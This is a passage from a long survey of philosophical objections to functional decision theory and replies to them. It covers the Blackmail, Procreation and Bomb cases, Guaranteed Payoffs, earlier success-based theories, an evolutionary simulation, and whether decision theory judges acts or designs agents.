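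Schwarz finds it insane to refuse the blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse rarely receive threats, but Schwarz objects that the agent has already received one, so avoiding blackmail is not an option.

Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted the same consequence in a case with larger sums, Mechanical Blackmail. A computer program will publish damaging information, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she wires the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. The FDT agent refuses even after she has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

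In 2022 a commenter on Schwarz's blog complained that Schwarz had overlooked this threshold. Schwarz agreed that the verdict depends on the error rate, but pointed out that FDT would still recommend refusing if the blackmailer were reliable enough. With a demand of $1 and a loss of $1,000,000, the blackmailer would have to threaten fewer than one refuser in a million. No human blackmailer is that reliable, so in practice FDT would nearly always recommend paying. The case is therefore a fairly weak objection to using FDT in everyday life. But Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as an account of what is rational, which should get unusual cases right too.

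FDT's supporters can reply that refusers do better on average. With the figures above, ten million people who would pay lose $10,000,000 in total, while ten million who would refuse lose $1,000,000, all of it lost by one person. Schwarz concedes that, across a population, selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents, but he denies that this determines what someone who has received the threat should do.

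### Procreation

Schwarz's second case, Procreation, is harder to answer by appealing to averages. An agent is deciding whether to have children. She is sure that having them would make her life miserable, but she would much rather live miserably than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

A causal decision theorist chooses not to have children, because nothing she does now can affect her father's decision. An evidential decision theorist makes the same choice. She already knows that she exists, so deciding not to have children can't be evidence that she doesn't exist.

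To apply FDT, suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to her, a life with children 60 and never existing 0. Let *d* be her probability that her father's choice came from the same function, and suppose that otherwise he would have had children. If the function returns "have children", she exists and gets 60. If it returns "don't", she exists only if her father was not using it, so the expected value is (1 − *d*) × 100. Having children has the higher expected value whenever *d* is above 40%, so in that case an FDT agent has children and is miserable. She does not use the fact that she exists to rule out never existing, just as she does not use the sight of a full box in the transparent Newcomb problem to rule out its being empty.

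In Blackmail, an agent's disposition to refuse protects her because the blackmailer is trying to predict what she will do, whereas in Procreation her existence depended on a choice her father made without predicting hers. If a thousand people all had fathers who followed FDT, those who follow CDT would remain childless and be content, while those who follow FDT would have children and be miserable. None of them would exist because of her own decision theory. Schwarz wrote in a 2019 comment that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in such a case.

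A defender could compare families instead of individuals. If children always follow their father's theory, a family that follows CDT dies out, while one that follows FDT continues. But this comparison favours FDT only if people who were never born count as losers. It also changes the case, since Schwarz's CDT agent has a father who followed FDT. A commenter on his blog objected that this makes the case unfair, because only the FDT agent faces a choice in which remaining childless goes with never existing. Yet both agents are alive, both had fathers who followed FDT, and they differ only in which theory they use to evaluate their options.

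Another commenter argued that the situation is impossible. On this view, the father's existence did not depend on his choice as his child's did, so he had no comparable reason to have children, and an FDT agent in his position would not have had them. Schwarz replied that the agent only needs reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. Schwarz added that he was willing to be corrected by a proper application of FDT. The commenter does have a point about the verdict, because it requires father and child to have run the same function on sufficiently similar inputs, and FDT has no settled standard for that. It is therefore less certain that FDT recommends having children in Procreation than that it recommends refusing in Blackmail, though the Procreation recommendation, if FDT does make it, is harder to defend.

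### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take that box you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she explained that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

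CDT recommends Right, because taking Left would cause the agent's death. EDT also recommends Right, because the agent can see the bomb, so learning that she took Left would mean learning that she was about to die. FDT recommends Left, even though the agent knows that it will kill her. She reasons that if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" as well, so the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty and she would have saved $100.

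MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility.

1. A decision theory is acceptable only if it satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs.
2. In Bomb, the agent is certain that the bomb is in Left and certain what each choice would bring.
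3. Paying $100 is better for her than burning to death.
4. So an acceptable theory recommends Right.
5. FDT recommends Left.
6. So FDT is not an acceptable theory.

The case against taking Left does not require the agent to be completely certain that the bomb is real. If she is 99.9% sure, taking Left to save $100 is hardly more attractive. This answers the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill himself replies that an agent may treat something as certain if it is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

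Guaranteed Payoffs is weaker than the principle behind the simplest argument for two-boxing. Schwarz calls that principle "Could-Have-Done-Better": you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. One-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem violates it, because the agent knows that taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more. It does not violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because she doesn't know whether the opaque box is full. An evidential decision theorist can therefore accept Guaranteed Payoffs and still take one box, so MacAskill's argument from that principle does not depend on the dispute between CDT and EDT.

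The case may seem compelling partly because the outcome is horrific. A commenter on MacAskill's post compared it to a button that pays $100 and has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning you to death. Many people would hesitate to press it, although they accept far larger risks when they drive across town to save money. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes FDT's verdict less shocking, but FDT still violates Guaranteed Payoffs because the agent chooses to lose $1,000 when she could lose $100.

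### Judging by the prior

Demski rejects the first premise, that an acceptable theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs. He holds that a choice should be judged by the probabilities that define the decision problem, before the agent has seen anything. In Bomb, an agent whose policy is to take Left has a one in 10²⁴ chance of dying, while an agent whose policy is to take Right always pays $100. If dying is as bad as losing *D* dollars, taking Left costs *D* ÷ 10²⁴ dollars on average, so it is the better policy unless *D* exceeds 10²⁶. If *D* is 10 million, a more ordinary figure, the average cost is 10⁻¹⁷ dollars.

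Demski compares MacAskill's objection to criticising a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. He argues that someone who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour has not bet badly. A MIRI staff member who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly argued that we should judge people's decision to board a plane that then crashes by what they knew when they boarded.

The agent in Bomb differs importantly from the gambler and the passengers, who chose before the bad luck came and could not take their choices back. She has not yet chosen, so she is more like a gambler who has seen the dice land against her, can still walk away without paying, and pays anyway. Demski needs to defend that choice, which is not obviously rational just because the original bet was good.

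Demski's defence depends on what counts as the decision problem. He says that anyone stating a problem should specify how agents are put into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". MacAskill begins after the agent has seen the bomb, but he also mentions a predictor and her error rate, which imply that things could have gone differently. Demski thinks we may therefore evaluate the agent across all the ways the setup could have turned out. If MacAskill had said only that Left contains a bomb and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. The two descriptions present the same problem for CDT and EDT, but very different problems for FDT.

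He also states the disagreement in game-theoretic terms. Bomb can be drawn as a tree that starts with the prediction and branches according to what the agent sees and does. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every point in the tree. The strategy with the highest expected value from the start includes taking Left on seeing the bomb. CDT's recommendation requires a strategy that is also best from each later point onward, which game theorists call subgame-optimality. This argument doesn't require impossible suppositions, so Demski can defend the verdict in Bomb without first solving FDT's problem with them. But it leaves open whether a rational agent should keep to the best overall strategy once she reaches a point where it is bad for her.

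### What the simulated agent sees

Whether FDT recommends Left depends on what the simulated agent sees when the predictor runs her, which MacAskill didn't specify. Wei Dai raised this question in a comment on MacAskill's post. She might see an empty Left box or one with a bomb in it. The table shows what the real agent loses under three policies in each version.

| Policy | Simulation sees Left empty | Simulation sees a bomb in Left |
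|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | Nothing, but one chance in 10²⁴ of death | Nothing, but one chance in 10²⁴ of death |
| Take Left if it is empty, Right if there is a bomb | Nothing, but one chance in 10²⁴ of paying $100 | $100, almost always |
| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, it will sensibly take Left, and the predictor will leave Left empty. A real agent who sees a bomb can then conclude that the predictor has made an error, which happens once in 10²⁴ predictions. The agent's choice on seeing the bomb did not affect the prediction, so the agent should take Right, which UDT also recommends. In this version, the premise that FDT recommends Left is false.

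If the simulation sees a bomb, the prediction depends on what the agent does when she sees one. Always taking Left is then the best policy by the prior, and MacAskill's reading of FDT is correct. But the agent might now be the simulation. If she is disposed to take Left, her simulation sees a bomb every time, while the real person sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases. On seeing a bomb, she should therefore think she is almost certainly the simulation, in which case taking Left would save the real person $100.

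Dai thinks a version of MacAskill's argument survives this reply. Suppose the agent cares only about herself, meaning whoever is having this very experience. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, taking Left will burn her to death. She should therefore take Right. UDT can't accommodate this reasoning, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". In effect, it requires an agent to care about her copies. Dai says this may not matter to someone designing an AI, who has no obvious reason to give it selfish values of this kind, but people plausibly do have them.

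Another commenter replied that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agreed, but thought she could say that she had not bound herself and that Right was now the rational choice. He was not sure how to answer her unless someone could show that her values were mistaken.

Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the suggestion that the agent might be the simulation. The blogger stipulates in the 2026 critique that the simulation is not conscious, so the agent, who is conscious, knows that she is not the simulation. A predictor might also be very accurate without simulating anyone. The suggestion also gives little support to FDT in particular, because a causal decision theorist who thought she was probably the simulation, and who cared about the real person, would take Left too. Her act would cause the predictor to leave the box empty.

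A Less Wrong user, dxu, gave a related reply that does not require a conscious simulation. Dxu argued that an agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer is very likely a hypothetical version of herself in a situation that never happened, and that her choice determines whether she is real. Schwarz answered that he was sure that he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see roughly what dxu meant, but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

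### Cooperating across a coin toss

The MIRI staff member objected that Guaranteed Payoffs prevents an agent from cooperating with herself across the possible outcomes of a chance event. Suppose a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. If you call it correctly, you can demand $2, which the predictor pays only if she predicts that you would have paid after losing. If you call it wrongly, you owe $1 but can back out. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and a policy of backing out is worth nothing.

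Suppose you bet on heads and the coin lands tails. You now know that paying would cost you $1 and gain you nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should back out. A predictor who foresees this will never pay you when you win. An FDT agent pays, because she can collect on heads only if she would pay on tails. The bet has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, but the stakes are too small for the critic to rely on the outcome being horrifying.

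The critic answers that the agent already knows how the coin landed. She can no longer win $2, and no other version of her exists in a world where it landed heads to receive the money. Calling this cooperation treats a possibility that did not happen as if it were another person with a claim on her. The staff member's argument shows that followers of Guaranteed Payoffs miss out on some profitable bets. Critics accept this but deny that it makes paying rational after the toss.

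Bentham's Bulldog gives a case that doesn't rely on a rare mistake. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes you only if he expects that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. An agent who would cut off the leg has a 99.9% chance of waking, compared with 0.1% for one who would not. If waking is worth far more to you than the leg, FDT recommends cutting it off, even though you have already been awake for thirty years.

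In Bomb, a supporter of FDT can say that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. In this case, almost everyone who would cut off a leg wakes up and has to do it. The supporter can still say that these people are better off than those who never wake. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the agent gives up a leg instead of $1,000, and does so after a long delay. A critic who thinks a rational agent pays the driver has to explain why the agent should not also cut off her leg.

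### The premises each side needs

Guaranteed Payoffs implies that the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay once she is safely in the city, because she then knows that paying will only make her $1,000 poorer. Several commenters on MacAskill's post pointed this out. One added that a country following the principle would not retaliate after a nuclear attack if retaliation gained it nothing, and so could not deter the attack by threatening to retaliate. A critic of FDT can accept these results, or can say that the agent should pay for moral reasons. But anyone who thinks that self-interest alone makes it rational to pay must reject the principle or allow exceptions to it.

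Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general reason to doubt that any such principle is neutral. Causal decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better when everything else is held fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that decision theories differ on what to hold fixed, so each has its own notion of dominance. Guaranteed Payoffs is more neutral, since followers of both CDT and EDT can accept it. But it assumes that an agent should ignore possibilities she has ruled out, which followers of FDT deny.

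Most critics of FDT accept that an agent would do well to bind herself to taking Left before the predictor examines her, and FDT's supporters could argue from there. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz explains why a critic need not take this further step. Binding yourself means turning your future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent who knew about Newcomb's problem beforehand would bind herself to one-boxing, but it does not follow that an agent who is still free to choose should take one box.

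*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. But a critic can grant this dependence in Bomb and still say that it no longer matters, because the predictor has already made a mistake and the agent can see the result.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to make the advice more palatable, without changing the practical recommendations, by treating it as something like cooperation with your past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. An agent who values that kind of loyalty has a reason to take Left. But MacAskill's agent made no promise to her past self, and nothing in the case implies that she values such loyalty enough to burn to death for it.

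Schwarz says that neither side can prove its judgment about Blackmail from neutral premises, and the same appears to be true of Bomb. Guaranteed Payoffs gives no weight to possibilities that the agent has ruled out, while Demski's standard gives them the weight they had at the start. A person can hold either view consistently. Demski mainly wanted to show that FDT's choice is optimal by one consistent standard, even if a critic rejects that standard. The MIRI staff member conceded that going from considering only what your act causes to everything connected with your decision "does need justification", and that the case for it had not been as compelling as it should be.

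## Whether the theory judges acts or designs agents

Demski defended the choice in Bomb by appealing to expected value under the agent's prior, a standard the FDT paper never states. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more simply that FDT "outperforms" CDT and EDT because its followers end up with more utility. Whether they do depends on what one measures and on what a decision theory is for, since working out which act is rational for an agent now may be a different task from working out how an engineer should design an agent to make decisions.

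### What "more utility" could mean

MacAskill goes through the paper's statements about performance in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and finds that they measure success in several ways:

- **Over a lifetime.** Followers of FDT get more of what they want out of life, so anyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows it.
- **On average over repetitions.** Of all agents who face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion again and again, the one who takes one box and smokes does best.
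- **In expectation.** In the transparent Newcomb problem, followers of FDT almost always see a full box and followers of CDT almost always see an empty one.
- **In "fair" problems.** FDT appears superior wherever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand.

MacAskill objects that the best theory to follow over a lifetime depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow anything else. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he did not know what was inside, but CDT if he had looked, because she would then leave with an extra thousand. He also doubts that any of the three theories is the best to run. Nobody can consider every possible act and state of the world before acting, so people rely on rough rules, and he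 is glad that he does too. He thinks that averages over repetitions face similar problems.

The expected utility of following a theory depends on when it is calculated. Before entering the room in the transparent Newcomb problem, a follower of FDT can expect far more money than a follower of CDT. Once two full boxes are in view, the follower of CDT leaves with $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares have the earlier comparison in mind, but Schwarz points out that in an obvious sense CDT does better here, and in Blackmail too. In a 2019 comment, he proposed comparing theories across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents on that test, though he conceded that he could not prove it was the right one.

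The two comparisons differ in whether a theory gets credit for the situations its followers end up in. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to give this credit when an agent's own dispositions bring those situations about. An engineer who wanted to build an agent with the highest lifetime utility would certainly count them. But he adds that even the engineer might have reason to avoid FDT, for instance if someone offered FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents excellent ones.

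### "Fair" problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to fair problems to set aside this kind of persecution. MacAskill thinks the resulting argument is weak, because they admit they cannot define fair problems precisely, and they do not explain why this class of problems matters. Schwarz objects that every precise definition favours some decision theory. If "depends on" in the definition means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means the kind of dependence that "would" statements express, a causal decision theorist will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents get more utility in the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

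The philosopher Preston Greene gives a cleaner definition in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). He calls a problem "theory-extensional" if its conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem qualifies, because the predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box. A problem in which a demon kills followers of CDT does not qualify, and the deaths are no evidence against CDT. Greene compares this to a flu treatment trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the treatment and none who receive the placebo. The results would not show that the treatment fails.

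This definition doesn't mention subjunctive dependence, so it avoids the charge of being tailored to FDT. But it doesn't establish the conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares want, because a causal decision theorist can agree that Newcomb's problem is fair in Greene's sense and still ask which act does best given what the box contains. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem, whereas the draft that Schwarz refereed described FDT as doing at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem.

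### A standard for acts and a method for choosing

MacAskill thinks the confusion comes from conflating a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure, which moral philosophers distinguish. A criterion of rightness is the standard that makes an act right or rational. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent, but you will play badly if you think only about that, and better if you follow rules such as not bringing your queen out too early. Likewise, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is whatever produces the most wellbeing, and that people produce more of it by keeping their promises than by calculating consequences.

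Philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria for assessing acts directly. When Yudkowsky and Soares write about performance, they mostly discuss which procedure would serve an agent best. On MacAskill's reading, they then call an act rational if it conforms to that procedure. Some moral philosophers similarly judge a set of rules by its consequences and an act by whether it follows the rules. If FDT works this way, MacAskill finds it odd to treat it as a rival to CDT and EDT.

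His alternative, global CDT, applies the causal standard to everything one might want to evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act is to defect, but the right sort of person to be may be someone who cooperates, either because you will face many such dilemmas or because other people can tell what you are like and treat you accordingly. MacAskill says much the same about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. He does not call this "rational irrationality", because it is the act of cooperating that is irrational and the character leading to it that is rational to have.

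Global CDT explains, without any impossible suppositions, why it can seem wise to be a person who pays the driver. But it agrees with FDT only when having a certain character causes the benefit. If a predictor filled the boxes before you were born, your character had no effect on her, so global CDT favours being a two-boxer as well as taking both boxes. An FDT agent takes one box no matter when the prediction was made. Global CDT also gives someone deciding whether to pay the driver separate verdicts on the act and the character, and does not combine them into one piece of advice. MacAskill would presumably answer that the question is about an act, so the verdict on acts applies.

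### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz suggests that a designer could also keep CDT and change the agent's values so that she resists blackmail and cooperates with her twin. In his version of the twin dilemma, two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose one prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, and so wants to minimize the total. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and may be much better, so a causal decision theorist who cares this much about her twin stays silent.

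Pride can also protect an agent from blackmail. A man who would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than submit has a causal reason to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. He answers the suggestion that evolution should have favoured FDT by saying that evolution could have given us pride and sympathy instead.

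Schwarz's proposal explains people's actual behavior well, but it has a drawback for a designer whose goals are fixed. A proud agent refuses to pay even a blackmailer who never tried to predict her and whom a reputation for pride could not have deterred. An FDT agent pays in that case, because the threat did not depend on what her decision function returns. The designer would have to tune the proud agent's pride to the threats she is likely to meet, while an FDT agent is supposed to work out case by case whether to pay. How much of an advantage this is depends on how well FDT identifies which threats depend on the agent's decision function.

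### Philosophers who had reached similar ground

Schwarz had complained as a referee that the paper did not mention Gauthier or Justin Fisher. Both belong to a small philosophical tradition that ties rationality to success. Greene traces this tradition through several earlier theories.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. He called a person with such a disposition a "constrained maximiser". Greene restates the idea as a rule that if following a plan once maximised expected utility, you should carry out the acts it includes when the time comes. This supports one-boxing if you evaluate the plan before the prediction, but two-boxing if you evaluate it afterwards, and Gauthier did not specify when to evaluate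 it.

Gauthier later adopted a weaker view, on which you should follow a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. Someone in Parfit's hitchhiker should still pay, because without the commitment she would have died in the desert. But in Schwarz's Blackmail case, someone who had planned to refuse should now pay the $1, since refusing brings ruin. FDT is therefore closer to Gauthier's earlier theory than to his later one. FDT also doesn't have to specify when plans should be evaluated, because it evaluates the output of a function.

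Fisher's disposition-based decision theory likewise judges a choice by the disposition to make it, and Schwarz says that cases like Blackmail and the twin dilemma motivated both Fisher and Gauthier. Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, guessed in 2019 that Schwarz's complaint about missing references was completely legitimate. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier, Meacham and Spohn among the forerunners in the public version, but Schwarz had wanted them to explain how FDT relates to the earlier proposals.

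Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) comes closest to the updateless side of MIRI's work. It considers a principle suggested by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves to a course of action. In one of their cases, Satan's Apple, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, each further piece makes her slightly better off, so according to both CDT and EDT, she should accept it. She accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number.

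Meacham rejects the principle, so he counts results like this one against the standard theories. He also asks whether a theory recommends itself, meaning that its followers' choices are among the best by the theory's own measure of expected utility. CDT fails this test in Satan's Apple, and EDT fails it in the transparent Newcomb problem, where an EDT follower could have expected much more money from a rule of always taking one box. This test is fairer than counting the winnings because it judges each theory by its own standard.

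Meacham uses a case from Arntzenius to show that counting the winnings doesn't consistently favour EDT over CDT either. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. EDT recommends the Red Sox whatever she tells you, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. A follower of EDT can expect to win once, lose nine times and finish $7 down. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 up. An FDT agent should do the same, since its output has no effect on who wins.

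Meacham's own proposal is "cohesive decision theory". An agent should follow the comprehensive strategy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem, that she would have chosen by her initial probabilities. Greene gives the formula:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · u(wᵢ)

Here *CS* is a comprehensive strategy, *ic* gives the agent's initial probabilities, *wᵢ* is a possible world and *u* is its utility. This is nearly the formula for the repaired version of UDT, which also scores complete policies by the prior. Meacham leaves open whether to read the colon causally or evidentially. Greene objects that on the evidential reading, the agent abstains from smoking in the smoking lesion problem. On the causal reading, she benefits from adopting a one-boxing strategy only if the prediction hasn't been made yet, and given only her initial probabilities, she doesn't know what time it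 is. With the usual payoffs and a nearly perfect predictor, she should adopt it only if the probability that the prediction is still to come is above 0.1%. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem, because it relies on suppositions about the output of a function and not on causation and time. He finds that FDT's motivation otherwise matches Meacham's exactly.

In 2012, Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should take one box if they use a richer causal model that includes the beliefs, desires and intentions that produce the act. The predictor responds to these, so they cause both the act and the prediction. Spohn's model resembles FDT's graph, but it has a state of the agent's mind where FDT has a mathematical function. Because all its arrows are causal, it requires no impossible suppositions. For the same reason, it doesn't help with two distant strangers who happen to reason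 alike, whom FDT treats as making one decision.

Greene asks what a good experiment on decision-making would vary. If it varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing always brings $1,000 more. If it varies the theory that agents follow and lets the predictor respond, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing end up richer, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. In the smoking case, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so smoking comes out ahead in both experiments. Greene favours varying the theory. He accepts that false beliefs or bad luck can keep people from their goals, but finds it odd to think that being rational should hinder them too.

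These verdicts match FDT's, but Greene's causal version of the approach differs from FDT when the prediction came before the agent was born. The agent's decision theory could not have affected that prediction, so he thinks an experiment on such cases would test whatever produced the agent rather than how rationally she decides. Unlike most of the earlier writers, Greene was in direct contact with Levinstein and Soares, whom he thanks for their comments, and he cites both FDT papers as manuscripts. His view is a minority one even in the volume where it appeared, *Newcomb's Problem*. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, most contributors apply rationality primarily to choices, while Greene and Chrisoula Andreou explore the view that it applies to dispositions.

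### A simulated contest

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), Noah Topper of the University of Central Florida tried to settle the question of performance by simulation. Topper had agents play three games over many generations. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed type at random.

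In the first game, 10,000 agents met in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators scored 7 each, two defectors scored 4 each, and a lone defector scored 10 while the cooperator scored 1. A third of the agents always defected, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Each agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated that the other agent also followed FDT. They averaged 6.8 in the first generation, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and went on to dominate.

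When the signal was right only 60% of the time, cooperating was never worthwhile for FDT agents, and they did no better than the defectors. They began to win at about 65%. When Topper started the population with nine CDT agents for every FDT agent, FDT still took over eventually, but only with mutation (random changes of type). FDT agents were at first too rare to trust a signal that they had met one another, so they defected too until mutation had made the two groups about equal. Without mutation, the ratio stayed at around nine to one.

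The second game was the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT agents could expect 9,910 per round and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spread quickly. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs.

In the third game, each player guessed a number from 0 to 100 and tried to come closest to two-thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the CDT agents guessed 23.68 in the first round and the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. The population eventually settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper had programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when they estimated the average, and acknowledged that this made their behaviour rather shallow. CDT doesn't require this, because someone who thinks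 her guess has no influence on other people's guesses can still predict them.

The prisoner's dilemma and the Newcomb game are better tests, and they show that agents with FDT's dispositions can spread when others can partly read those dispositions. Schwarz had already granted something close to this about purely selfish agents. Topper did not include the CDT agents that Schwarz would build, who care about others, and left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity. Most importantly, the simulation rewards agents for the situations their dispositions get them into, so it uses the measure of success that two-boxers reject. Topper hoped that an evolutionary contest would dissolve some philosophical questions about rationality, but such a contest can't show that its measure of success is the right one.

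### What to do and what to build

The two sides may be answering different questions, a suggestion that came up in 2019 when Shlegeris took questions from readers online. One reader was troubled that the philosopher Hilary Greaves had said it was unclear whether the theories from AI research were a real competitor to CDT and EDT. Shlegeris replied that he found the published criticisms unpersuasive, and that it was awkward to disagree with the most obvious experts. He guessed that academics were less interested than MIRI in how to write down a decision theory that would have good results if someone built an agent to use it. He also mentioned the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that the disagreement was mostly about which questions decision theory should answer.

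A participant sympathetic to CDT argued that philosophers who accept it as a standard for acts need not believe that anyone should build a machine that always meets it. Building a machine is an act, and CDT recommends building whichever machine will have the best effects. Before any prediction has been made, that will be a machine that takes one box. The participant did not want AI systems to follow CDT consistently, and knew of other supporters of CDT who agreed. On this view, much of the dispute is irrelevant to engineering, although the participant later became less sure that the theories would always agree about what to build.

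The 2026 proposal to rename the subject "commitment theory" turns this division of labour into advice for individuals. Everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself to refuse blackmail before a predictor examined you, you should. Under the proposal, you would make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Decision theory would remain the study of which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study how people should bind their future selves to make irrational ones. The author intends this to leave FDT's practical advice unchanged, but thinks the usual framing is closer to the truth.

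Many critics could accept the commitment as a sensible policy, but it doesn't handle every case that FDT does. A commitment you make today cannot influence a prediction made last year. The author replies that hardly anyone has been predicting us closely enough for this to matter. That is a fair practical point, but it doesn't make the two theories equivalent. The proposal also leaves open what it would have been good to commit to when another agent is similar but not identical to you. This raises the problem of impossible suppositions again, which the author sets aside as a separate issue.

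Some of FDT's supporters reject a division of labour. They hold that FDT is a theory of rational choice in the ordinary sense, and that CDT is mistaken about what rational choice is. The Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem* states the principle of rational choice for this family of theories as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." This is advice to whoever is choosing, not to a designer. One supporter who joined the 2019 exchange argued that a good decision is the same thing in a brain as in a computer, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. The supporter also argued that if technology could copy human minds, people would face real twin dilemmas and CDT would give them bad advice. On this account, the theory is called "functional" because it concerns what an agent's choices should be, not how she arrives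 at them.

This supporter also thought it counted against CDT that its followers would choose to stop following it. The rule they would adopt instead is awkward. Someone who gave up CDT at twenty would cooperate with friends because of what they had learned together since then, but not because they had grown up together. The participant who favoured CDT replied that a standard can be correct even if people do better by not trying to follow it. Many philosophers say this about utilitarianism without regarding it as a refutation. The participant also thought it was worse for a theory to recommend acts that definitely make things worse, as FDT does in Bomb, than to have followers who would choose to abandon it, but had only intuition to support that ranking.

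The participant agreed that brains and computers should meet the same standard, and said that if FDT were a criterion, an act would be rational only if the procedure that would bring the agent the most expected value over her lifetime would choose it. Academic decision theorists have reason to care whether this criterion is true, because it directly contradicts CDT. But a supporter who adopts it can no longer answer MacAskill by saying that FDT is only a design for agents, and has to defend taking the box with the bomb as a rational act.

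## The argument for cooperating with distant, similar agents

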